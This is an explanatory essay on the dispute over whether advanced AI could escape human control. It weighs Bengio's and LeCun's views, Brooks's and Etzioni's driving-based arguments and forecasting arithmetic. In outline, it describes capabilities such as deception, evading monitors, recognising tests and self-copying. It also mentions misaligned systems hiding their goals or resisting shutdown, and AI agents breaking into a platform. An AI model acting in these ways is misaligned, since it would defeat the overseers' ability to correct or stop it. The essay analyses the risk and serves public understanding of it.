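# Could Advanced AI Escape Human Control? The Dispute Among Researchers and the Argument from Driverless Cars

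## What is disputed, and the terms the dispute uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over whether advanced AI systems could escape human control. Those who hold the catastrophic-risk view think this is likely enough, and would be bad enough, to require action now. Capability skeptics reply that today's kind of AI is far from having the abilities needed to escape. They often cite driverless cars, arguing that machines that still cannot drive like a person pose no such threat.

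Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton, disagree. Bengio told the news agency AFP on 15 September 2026 that humanity is "losing control" of the technology (The Straits Times, *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*). Two months earlier, AI agents (programs that take a series of actions on their own) had broken into the platform Hugging Face. LeCun had argued the opposite earlier in the year at an AI summit in India. He said that AI can pass the bar exam and win mathematics Olympiads, yet there are no "self-driving cars that can teach themselves to drive in 20 hours of practice" as any 17-year-old does. He concluded that something big is still missing, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun pushes back on AGI hype at India AI Summit*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system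 that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks.) The summer's incidents appear not to have changed his mind, judging by Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

### Loss of control

Most of this debate now starts from a definition to which more than 100 experts contributed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is acting beyond the control of any person or institution, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, can do a wide variety of tasks. Bengio, who chaired the work, takes a side in the dispute, but the report also records that some experts find such scenarios implausible.

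The 2025 edition used slightly different wording, "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026). The newer wording also covers cases where people could regain control, but only with ruinous losses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and adds that even the impossible cases need not end in extinction. In plain terms, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

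Some writers use the phrase much more loosely. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called the term poorly defined, and on the loosest reading it already covers a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose some control to quite unimpressive AI, and have long been able to. In the quarrel above, "losing control" can describe a process that has already begun, while "zero concerns about human extinction" refers to the worst possible outcome of that process. Bengio and LeCun do disagree about that outcome, but part of the difference between their positions comes from the terms they use.

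Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person controls the AI but uses it to do harm, as when a fraudster uses it to write scam messages. It also differs from an ordinary malfunction, such as when a chatbot invents a legal precedent and a lawyer cites it. Someone notices the error and corrects the brief, and the software does not interfere. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside errors of this sort, but they say it would require systems that had substantially greater capabilities and used them to undermine oversight. The categories can overlap, since someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape control, and misuse would then become loss of control.

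People could also lose control slowly, without any system resisting them, by handing over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and treat it separately. The argument from driving has little bearing on it, since people can come to depend on mediocre machines. The dispute over driving concerns active loss of control.

### The worry in outline

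To escape human control, an AI system would need enough capability to undermine that control, a tendency to use it that way, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The capabilities Bengio and colleagues list are long-range planning, deception, persuasion, evading monitors, recognising when it is being tested, and copying itself to other computers. They define all of these by a system's observable behaviour, without assuming that it has experiences.

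The tendency is the harder idea. Developers train a system on examples or rewards, and the resulting behaviour may not be what they intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers wanted it to get the coin, but it had learned to go to that spot. This kind of mismatch is called misalignment. It is harmless in a game, but the worry is that a sufficiently capable system could keep pursuing the wrong goal while hiding that it was doing so or resisting shutdown.

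Misalignment alone does not amount to loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but that people might also control an unaligned one with strong enough safeguards. For control to be lost, oversight must also fail, and much of the technical argument is about that last step.

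The idea that AI could escape human control is as old as the field. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that the machines in the novel never do take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised similar concerns. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it.

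### Two questions

Participants in the dispute often merge the question of how capable AI will become, and how soon, with the question of whether people can keep very capable AI under control. An answer to one doesn't settle the other. Someone may expect machines of human ability only in 2070 and doubt that anyone will know how to control them then, while someone else expects them next year and trusts engineers to control them.

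LeCun is optimistic about control and doubtful about capability, and he shifts between the two arguments. At Sciences Po in Paris, the day after Bengio's interview, he said that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next words of a text, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) observes that his quarrel with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is about the technology as well as the risk. In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that he also said developers can tune language models to withhold dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards building AI is safer than building jets. Those last two claims are about control,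 so they would matter even if he were wrong about capability. Nothing about cars supports them, because a car's failure in heavy snow may be evidence of how limited AI is but does not show that people could stop a system without those limits.

### The vocabulary of driverless cars

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the standard scale for driving automation, which runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. Up to Level 2 a person is driving and must watch the road, even if the car steers and holds its speed. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready, because the system must bring the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong.

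Level 4 differs from Level 5 in its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which engineers designed the system. (The full name is operational design domain; BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard's wording.) A Level 4 car drives itself only inside its domain. Level 5 has no such limits, and FAME's *Level 5* (2025), a glossary entry based on the same standard, uses the word "unconditional". According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a Level 5 car can reach any destination, but a Level 4 car without controls for a human driver cannot reach every destination. The levels describe what a system is for and indicate little about how well it does it, so a car that drives poorly can still be Level 4.

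Level 4 cars may still get remote help from people. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, gives the example of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If a person in an operations centre steers the car round the vehicle with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car counts as Level 3. If the person sends an instruction and the car carries out the manoeuvre, that is remote assistance, and the car is Level 4.

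The distinction can seem trivial, and critics suspect that it hides a good deal of human labour. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the robotaxi company's remote staff only advise, and that about 70 of them are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000. That is one person for about 43 cars, too few to be driving them all. The ratio does not show how often the cars need help. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies, including Waymo, for that figure for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven declined to answer.

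Requests for help tend to come from rare cases, which seldom occur individually but are so varied that together they cause much of a system's failure. AVSC (2023), an industry best practice for remote assistance, uses the term "triggers" for the circumstances that prompt a request, which are those beyond what the system's designers built it to handle. A hypothetical example shows why rare cases are hard to eliminate. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and each occurred once in ten million miles, a car would meet one every thousand miles on average. Waymo reports over four million miles a week, so its fleet would meet about 4,000 odd situations weekly, but would meet any particular kind only about once every two and a half weeks. Fixing one kind would prevent only one in 10,000 of these encounters.

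The last term, Moravec's paradox, is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. It is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are often harder for machines than formal reasoning, which people find hard. According to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*, LeCun used it in India to explain how a machine can pass the bar exam but be worse than a house cat at dealing with the physical world. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that leading models answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image or reason about physical space.

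However, the paradox also weakens LeCun's argument. If human intuition about what is easy is a poor guide to what machines can do, then their failure at an "easy" task like driving is weak evidence about how they will do at "hard" ones like breaking into computer networks.

### Four meanings of "AI cannot drive"

People who say that AI cannot drive may mean any of four things:

1. No car can drive everywhere a person can. There is no Level 5.
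2. Cars that do drive themselves still fail in rare cases.
3. Machines need far more practice than people do to learn to drive.
4. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, do not drive.

LeCun's remark in India mixed two of these. He began, "We don't even have self-driving cars." Taken literally, that was false, since Waymo was then giving over 400,000 rides a week, but it is defensible if he meant Level 5. His next point, which the number of rides doesn't affect, was about sample efficiency, meaning how little practice or data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. He contrasted the teenager's 20 hours of practice with the millions of hours of driving data already available to machines.

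Each claim could be true or false independently of the others. Engineers might reach Level 5 with a system that needed billions of miles of training, in which case machines would still be slow learners. A teenager learns fast but still handles rare cases badly. The successes and failures of driverless cars are only indirect evidence about general-purpose models, because a robotaxi runs on a system built for driving, while the agents that worry Bengio work on computers.

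### The form of the driving rebuttal

Laid out in steps, the rebuttal is short.

- Premise: AI cannot drive as a person can.
- Linking assumption: a system able to escape human control would need the same abilities whose absence keeps AI from driving like a person.
- Conclusion: AI is not close to escaping human control, and fears that it will are mistaken or premature.

LeCun suggests that the missing ability is a world model, an internal representation of one's surroundings used to predict what will happen next and to cope with unfamiliar situations. This makes the linking assumption somewhat plausible. People trying to regain control of a system would do things it had never practised against, and a system that needs a vast number of examples to learn each new skill should lose to them. The assumption is much weaker if the premise means only that no car can drive itself everywhere, because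 a system does not obviously need to be able to drive on icy roads to copy itself to another server.

Bengio and colleagues' list of relevant capabilities also includes no physical skills. But in the Straits Times interview, Bengio connected the possible destruction of humanity with a longer-term future in which AI no longer needs people to do things in the physical world. He also mentioned a shutdown of the banking system, which would be very serious and would not require robots. So the linking assumption could be true of the worst outcomes but false of lesser ones.

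The rebuttal's premise describes only the present. To show that the fears are premature, the rebuttal also needs evidence that the missing ability will stay missing for a good while, or at least that it will appear in cars well before it appears in anything dangerous. If cars came to drive as well as people, the rebuttal would lose its premise, but the catastrophic-risk view would still need its own evidence, because the linking assumption is only that escape would require this ability, not that the ability would be enough for escape.

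Whether the premise is true depends on which of the four meanings a speaker has in mind, and for most of them observation can settle the question. The two sides disagree mainly about the linking assumption, which later sections test against the record of driverless cars and of AI systems that do not drive.

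## Up to 2022: driverless cars miss their dates and become an argument against AI risk

Forecasts about driverless cars had been both too pessimistic and too optimistic before anyone used the cars to argue about AI risk. In a 2004 book about which jobs computers would take over, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving as an example of work that would stay with people. They argued that turning left across oncoming traffic depends on so many factors at once that nobody was likely to find rules that would reproduce a driver's behavior. Frey and Osborne (2013) quoted the passage in *The Future of Employment* to show how fast the technology had advanced since. Google had announced in October 2010 that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves, and Nevada licensed one of its cars in 2012, according to Long Finance's *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*.

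### From the desert to the Google car

When Levy and Murnane wrote, the evidence supported their view. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004, and the best entrant covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. Two years later DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, and six vehicles finished while obeying traffic law and dealing with one another and with cars driven by people. Some of the engineers later built Google's cars, including Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon University's winning team.

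The economists Levy and Murnane wrongly assumed that building a driverless car would require someone to work out a driver's rules and write them down. They had a good argument against that method, which is probably hopeless, but engineers instead trained parts of the system on examples and gave the car laser sensors and detailed maps that no human driver has.

They were right, though, that the left turn is hard. Thirteen years after their book, Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, thought engineers would need another five to ten years to make it safe, according to *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017), a blog post that relays a Boston Globe report. He said the difficulty was predicting what other people on the road would do. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* ranks a left turn with no green arrow among the hardest manoeuvres for any driver, and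 describes how Waymo trained its cars for it. Frey and Osborne predicted in 2013 that truck driving "will soon be automated", but nine years later people still drove almost every truck.

### The promises for 2020

By then the optimists had a far worse record than the economists. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, begins with forecasts that agreed on 2020 as the year driverless cars would arrive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, quoted a series of promises by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, in his May 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*.

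| Made in | By | Forecast | Quoted or cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nissan's chief executive | Autonomous driving ready by 2020 | Mitchell |
| 2015 | The Guardian, in a headline | Drivers move to the back seat for good from 2020 | Mitchell |
| 2015 | Musk | Complete autonomy by 2017, with regulators' approval a year later | Brooks |
| 2016 | Business Insider | 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 | Mitchell |
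| 2016 | Musk | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Brooks |
| 2017 | NVIDIA and Audi | A self-driving car by 2020 | Mitchell |
| 2017 | Musk | People can safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Brooks |
| 2019 | Musk | More than a million fully self-driving cars within a year | Mitchell |

In mid-2021 Mitchell wrote that none of the forecasts for 2020 had come true. Brooks had publicly and correctly predicted that no Tesla taxis would be carrying paying passengers without a safety driver on 31 December 2020. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had replied that he would eat the taxis if there were a million of them, and asked Brooks to share the meal.

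Driverless cars did exist by then, however. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, and in June 2022 Cruise got permission to charge for late-night driverless rides in part of San Francisco. Both were Level 4 services in small operating domains. Over the same period Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving units, and Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which they had both funded. The forecasts had overestimated how many driverless cars there would be and how widely they could drive.

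This makes even the good forecasts hard to score. Ari Allyn-Feuer predicted in 2016 that Level 4 cars would not be commercial, or close to it, by 2021, and he counts this as a success in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Waymo's Phoenix service was both Level 4 and commercial, though tiny, so a strict judge might not count the forecast as correct. But he gave the right reason, the long tail of unusual situations, and the carmakers he was contradicting had promised much more than service in a few suburbs.

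Rare cases also explain why so many intelligent people believed the promises. Brooks was in the audience in 1987 when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself along the autobahn near Munich at 90 kilometres an hour. He thought the progress since then breathtaking, but told a Tesla enthusiast that good average performance leaves out the unusual cases, and that these cases were delaying deployment. According to an article he quotes, Uber aimed in 2019 for its safety drivers to step in only once every 13 miles, and was well short of that. At 30 miles an hour, a car that met the target would average 26 minutes between interventions, so it could give a visitor a flawless ride round the block and still be far from ready to drive alone.

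Many of the rare cases are social. Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* (2017) describes the "Pittsburgh Left", in which drivers let one oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light turns green. Raj Rajkumar, who led Carnegie Mellon's research on autonomous cars, told the journal that there was an endless list of cases in which people know when to bend or break the rules. Levy and Murnane had made a similar point about left turns.

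In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2021) re-examined his own error, which commentators rarely do. He had taken the successful desert trials as a sign that computing had finally transformed transport, but they had solved "only the easiest part of the problem". He also admitted to some wishful thinking, because he had never much liked driving and was approaching the age at which people have to give it up. In *Transcript of Currents 036*, the host of The Jim Rutt Show recalled that Jim Hackett, a former head of Ford, was by about then predicting true Level 5 for 2030, "if we're lucky".

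### The quarrel over risk starts without cars

The public argument about AI risk began separately. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could be catastrophic for them. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, answered in 2015 that worrying about AI turning evil was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison skeptics have repeated ever since.

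In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled fellows of the main American AI society on when they expected superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, and more than nine in ten chose "more than 25 years" or "never". Etzioni concluded in MIT Technology Review that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence being close, and most of the fellows thought it would come eventually.

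Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, but Ng's comparison still has some force. Effort spent on a very distant danger is taken from nearer ones, and people who act too early may prepare for the wrong thing. It therefore mattered how distant the danger was, and in 2016 both sides had little evidence on that beyond the opinions of experts.

Driverless cars seemed to offer a better example, because driving is a familiar task and anyone could see whether the companies had met their public deadlines. In December 2018, Kelsey Piper reported in an explainer on AI risk for the news site Vox that skeptics were already citing the cars. Brooks developed the example into a full argument the next spring.

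### Brooks's lower bound

Brooks's AGI is a machine with the capabilities of a person, driving included. His post of May 2019 can be set out in five steps:

1. A machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. A machine might drive that well without general intelligence, so human-level driving is a lower bound: AGI cannot come before it.
3. Urmson, who had led Google's project and now headed the driverless-car company Aurora, put driverless cars 30 to 50 years away.
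4. So AGI is at least 30 to 50 years away.
5. The world will have changed so much by then that nobody can say anything sensible today about the threat AGI might pose.

He argued more abstractly in a reply to a reader that AGI is "strictly a superset" of driving, so if there is good reason to think automating driving will take 30 to 50 years, AGI will take at least as long.

The fourth step follows from the first three. It can also be stated in probabilities, which allows for uncertainty about the dates. For any year, the chance that AGI exists by then cannot be greater than the chance that a machine able to drive like a person exists by then. Someone in 2019 who gave AGI a 40% chance by 2030 had to give human-level driving at least a 40% chance by 2030. Brooks cites a survey at a 2018 conference on human-level AI in which 37% of respondents expected it within five to ten years. On his definition,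 those people were committed to expecting that by 2028 a machine would be able to drive anywhere a person could.

The argument depends heavily on how AGI is defined. One reader asked whether an AGI would have to be able to drive at all, since driving is more of a reflex than a form of reasoning. Someone replied under the post that a machine that can't do what people can learn to do is not as general as a person. This is fair for Brooks's sense of the word, but if "AGI" means a system that can do any job people do at a computer, the bound no longer applies.

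The weak step in Brooks's argument is his use of Urmson's forecast. In the article that Brooks quotes, Urmson says that driverless cars will be slowly integrated onto the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". A reader posted fuller quotations from other interviews, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a gradual phasing-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that Urmson plainly meant Level 5 by the longer figure, and that the early deployments would be in restricted places. The quotations seem to support the reader. How long cars take to spread depends on factories, laws and how often people replace their vehicles, so a machine could have the ability decades before most cars on the road had it. Brooks needed the date when the ability first exists to put a bound on AGI, and Urmson had not given one.

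Urmson had once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. Brooks treats his change of mind as an admission by an enthusiast, which carries some weight, but a forecaster who was once far too optimistic could now be too pessimistic. Brooks's argument also rests on a predicted date, so it is strange that he explains in the comments that he gives 2300 as his own date for AGI to illustrate the "absolute inanity" of predicting such dates.

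Brooks also overstates his conclusion. He writes that the experts whom Martin Ford interviewed for a recent book were on average wildly optimistic about AGI. Their average forecast was 2099. Brooks was one of the 18 and had answered 2200. Without him the average is about 2093, still more than two decades after the end of Urmson's range, so on average the experts comfortably respected the bound. To call them optimists, Brooks has to add that driving is a "very low bound", with AGI much further off than the cars. He offers only his judgement for this, without a figure.

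The larger gap in Brooks's argument is between AGI and danger. He moves from the claim that AGI is far off to doubts about an existential threat any time soon, which assumes that only a full AGI could be such a threat. His superset argument cannot show this. Suppose that driving requires perception, quick reactions and a sense of what pedestrians will do, and that escaping control requires planning, deception and skill with computer networks. AGI would include all six abilities, so a delay in the three needed for driving would delay AGI. It would not necessarily delay a system that had the other three and could not drive. Which abilities loss of control really requires is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it came later.

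A long wait for AGI also doesn't settle whether to worry about it. Allyn-Feuer and his co-author Ted Sanders estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 there will be AGI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, but in the same essay they say that AGI is a potential existential threat and worth worrying about today.

### Etzioni's canaries

In February 2020 Etzioni proposed a more careful approach than a poll in another MIT Technology Review article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. Coal miners used to take canaries underground because gas killed the birds before it killed the men, and Etzioni proposed to look for canaries in AI, achievements that would warn of human-level AI before it arrived. In an interview that autumn, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he said he had grown tired of speculative arguments in which one side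 said AI was a long way off and the other asked how they knew. He wanted to look for signs that AI was closer than people had thought. If there were none, people could go on treating the danger as hypothetical.

Human-level driving was the second canary on his list. He argued that driving is far harder than earlier AI tasks because it requires life-critical decisions in real time, in an unpredictable physical world full of other people. He added that AI could fail catastrophically in an atypical situation, such as a wheelchair user crossing the street. He thought society should put limited self-driving cars on the road as soon as they reduced accidents, but he would count the canary as fallen only when machines drove at a human level.

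The other canaries were a program that could formulate its own learning problems, an AI doctor that could do all of a doctor's job, and a program that could pass limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. His favourite was the program that formulates its own problems. He said that people choose the task, label the data and define success, so speaking of machine learning is like saying that baby penguins fish, when their parents catch the food and put it in their mouths. As an example of a limited Turing test, he told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa did not know. To answer, a program has to work out that "it" means the trophy. Researchers call such puzzles Winograd schemas.

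He rejected victories at games such as Go, another candidate, because human engineers had done most of the work of framing the problem. He also rejected the full Turing test, because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence, too late for the test to serve as a warning.

Brooks treats driving as a hurdle that AGI must clear, and a machine that cleared it might still be a century from AGI, whereas Etzioni treats human-level driving as a sign that AGI is on its way. Etzioni had told his opponents what would change his mind, which few people on either side had done. He also assured readers that once one of his canaries fell, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. Until then, he wrote, Ng's remark about Mars was entirely right.

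Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, went through Etzioni's article paragraph by paragraph (Kokotajlo (2020), in *Response to Oren Etzioni*). He first objected to Etzioni's claim to have replaced speculation with an empirical question. He argued that Etzioni was also guessing at the order of future technologies when he said self-driving cars and AI doctors would come before superintelligence, and that he had no more data on this than Bostrom.

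Kokotajlo accepted that machines were far from two of the canaries, formulating their own learning problems and replacing doctors, and that AGI would be close once they could do these things. He did not comment separately on driving. But he rejected the reassurance that there would be ample time. If human-level AI is near when the canaries start to fall, he wrote, there will not be ample time, and people should start to prepare before that point. He also called it naive to think that off-switches and red lines would be enough, and pointed to a literature on why they would not.

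The disagreement comes down to whether the time between a canary's fall and the arrival of dangerous AI is longer than the time needed to learn to make such AI safe. Waiting for the canary is reasonable only if it is. Etzioni's article contains no estimate of either length of time, so its word "ample" is unsupported. Kokotajlo gives no dates either, though he thinks the preparation could take many years. Uncertainty about both is a reason to start early, since starting late could do far more harm than starting early.

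Etzioni had anticipated something like this when he accused Bostrom and others of making a modern Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. An argument of that kind can justify almost anything. Kokotajlo replied that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon might be small, but it was much higher than the chance of a car accident today or a house fire, and people wear seatbelts and buy insurance. This answers the charge if his estimate is anywhere near right, because the wager goes wrong when probabilities are too tiny to tell apart, and a few per cent is not that small.

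He ended with a parody. By Etzioni's reasoning, a government could safely cut the budget for disease control until a local epidemic broke out, because an epidemic is a canary for a pandemic. This must have stung early in 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading. The comparison is imperfect, because there had been pandemics before and health officials knew roughly what to stockpile, whereas nobody in 2020 knew what kind of system an AGI would be. A reader of the reply saw this uncertainty as a reason to start early. One purpose of early work, the reader wrote, is to find out which lines of research lead to systems that people can use safely, and that knowledge is useful only if it comes well before AGI is near.

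### Would anyone recognise a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that AI could destroy humanity, had objected to the idea of a canary before Etzioni proposed his. His October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from an experiment in which smoke seeps into a room. People on their own usually report it, but people in a group mostly sit still, because each sees the others sitting still. A fire alarm tells people that there is a fire and also makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky argued that AGI will have no equivalent, and that whatever a machine achieves, respectable people will be able to say that AGI is decades away.

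As evidence, Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, one of them named a high score on Winograd schemas.

These puzzles later illustrated his point quite well. Another reader of Kokotajlo's reply observed that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had raised the best language-model score on them from 63% to 71%, while people scored about 92%. Someone else answered that a machine that matched the human score would impress them much less than one that could get through a conversation with an expert trying to trip it up. That may well be correct, since developers can tune a program to a fixed type of puzzle. But it means that a test chosen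 as a warning sign can start to look unimportant at about the time programs start to do well on it.

The record of driverless cars complicates Yudkowsky's history, however. Wright, an insider, thought success was far off when it was close, while Urmson and Musk, also insiders, expected it too soon. These cases suggest that people building a technology are bad at judging how much longer it will take, and that they err in both directions. That is a reason not to rely on their confidence, but it doesn't give us reason to expect a surprise soon.

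In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a method for choosing warning signs instead of relying on intuition. Experts from several fields would identify abilities that machines still lack, then draw a map in which an arrow from one ability to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. The warning signs, or canaries, are the abilities with many arrows leading out of them, or those that all the abilities beyond them depend on.

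As an illustration, they drew a map for human-level AI from interviews with 25 experts. Three candidates came out of it:

- representing things as separate items that can fill different roles, as *x* does in algebra;
- storing memories and reusing them flexibly;
- reasoning about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

Driving is not among them, and by this method it probably should not be. Driving like a person depends on other abilities and doesn't obviously make many others possible. It could still indicate progress toward AGI if no machine could drive that well without abilities that also matter for AGI, but then it would make more sense to watch those abilities directly. Cremer and Whittlestone are modest about their map, which they drew without the panel of experts that the method calls for. They also state, as Etzioni did not, that in some cases very rapid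 progress could follow a canary and leave little time to act.

### Why AI keeps being harder than it looks

Mitchell's 2021 paper attributes the repeated failure of AI forecasts to four fallacies, giving the skeptics an explanation that Brooks and Etzioni had not. As early as 1960, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that funding might collapse if, among other things, autonomous vehicles failed to appear, and about five years later the field did enter one of its "winters".

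One is the belief that narrow successes lie on a continuum leading to general intelligence. She borrows a joke from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Another is the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. Her example is again Ng, who wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. Driving consists largely of such tasks, so anyone who believed Ng's rule had reason to believe the carmakers.

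Mitchell also objects to names that overstate what a program does, which McDermott called "wishful mnemonics". Her examples are words like "learning" and "understanding", but Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" fits just as well. According to an article she cites, Tesla told California's regulators that the feature was not capable of autonomous driving. The remaining fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Much research on people suggests that human thought is closely connected to the body and the emotions.

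All this explains the missed dates well, but it is less clear that it supports the driving rebuttal. If narrow tasks do not lie on a single scale that ends in general intelligence, then neither success nor failure at driving is much evidence of how far away AGI is. A skeptic who uses Mitchell's argument to dismiss a triumph at Go cannot consistently cite the missing robotaxis as evidence that AGI is distant. Events since then fit this reading. Mitchell expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue, but the missed driving dates did not bring on a winter, and language models improved quickly in the same years that the cars fell behind schedule.

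Mitchell also disputes the catastrophic-risk view directly, with an argument about control as well as timing. Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, and imagines a superintelligence that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. Russell imagines one that solves climate change by eliminating humans. Mitchell writes that both assume a machine could be superintelligent yet lack common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure rationality separable from emotion and culture. If she is right, a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also have enough common sense not to do such things.

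One reply is that a machine might understand that people do not want to become paperclips and turn them into paperclips anyway, because understanding a wish is different from sharing it. Another is that Mitchell's evidence comes from human beings, in whom intelligence, emotion and culture grew up together, and does not show that they must go together in a machine. Etzioni, who shares her skepticism, drew the relevant comparison in his Stanford interview when he said that a Boeing 747 is not like a bird, though both fly. Mitchell herself says only that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated, which leaves Bostrom's view unproven but does not refute it.

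### How much a missed date should count

People can reject Brooks's strict bound and still think a missed date for driverless cars is some evidence against early AGI. This weaker claim is the most plausible form of the driving rebuttal. The following arithmetic uses invented numbers to show what it commits them to.

Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving early, say within 20 years. A carmaker has promised a driverless car by a certain date. If AGI is coming early, AI is presumably advancing fast, so the carmaker has a 50% chance of missing the date. Otherwise, the chance of a miss is 80%. Out of 1,000 possible futures that match these figures, AGI comes early in 300 and not in the other 700.

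| | AGI early | AGI not early | Chance of early AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date missed | 150 | 560 | 150 out of 710, or 21% |
| Date met | 150 | 140 | 150 out of 290, or 52% |

If the carmaker misses the date, the chance of early AGI falls from 30% to 21%, and the skeptic is right to feel somewhat encouraged. If the carmaker meets it, the chance rises to 52%. The estimate before the event must equal the average of the two possible estimates after it, weighted by the likelihood of each outcome. Here, 71% of 21 plus 29% of 52 is about 30. Whatever numbers are chosen, anyone who counts a miss as evidence against early AGI must therefore count a success as evidence for it.

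In this example, a miss subtracts 9 percentage points and a success adds 22. The miss has a smaller effect because most people expected it, and an expected event gives less reason to change one's mind than a surprising one. By 2019, anyone who had followed Musk's promises expected him to miss the next one, so another miss should have changed few minds.

It would also be a mistake to repeat the calculation for every broken promise. Treating four misses as separate evidence would lower the estimate from 30% to about 6%. But Musk's four promises in the earlier table were all about one company's cars and failed for much the same reason, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

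The calculation also depends on what counts as meeting the date. If a city fits its junctions with beacons so that simpler cars can cope, their success is weaker evidence about AI and should change the estimate less. Brooks expected driverless cars to arrive roughly this way. A Level 4 service in a few suburbs is also weaker evidence than a car that can go anywhere, and a skeptic may fairly say so if they did not previously treat the absence of such services as strong evidence. Etzioni guarded against changing the standard afterward by naming human-level driving as a canary in advance. Whether cars have since reached that level depends on what they can do in 2026.

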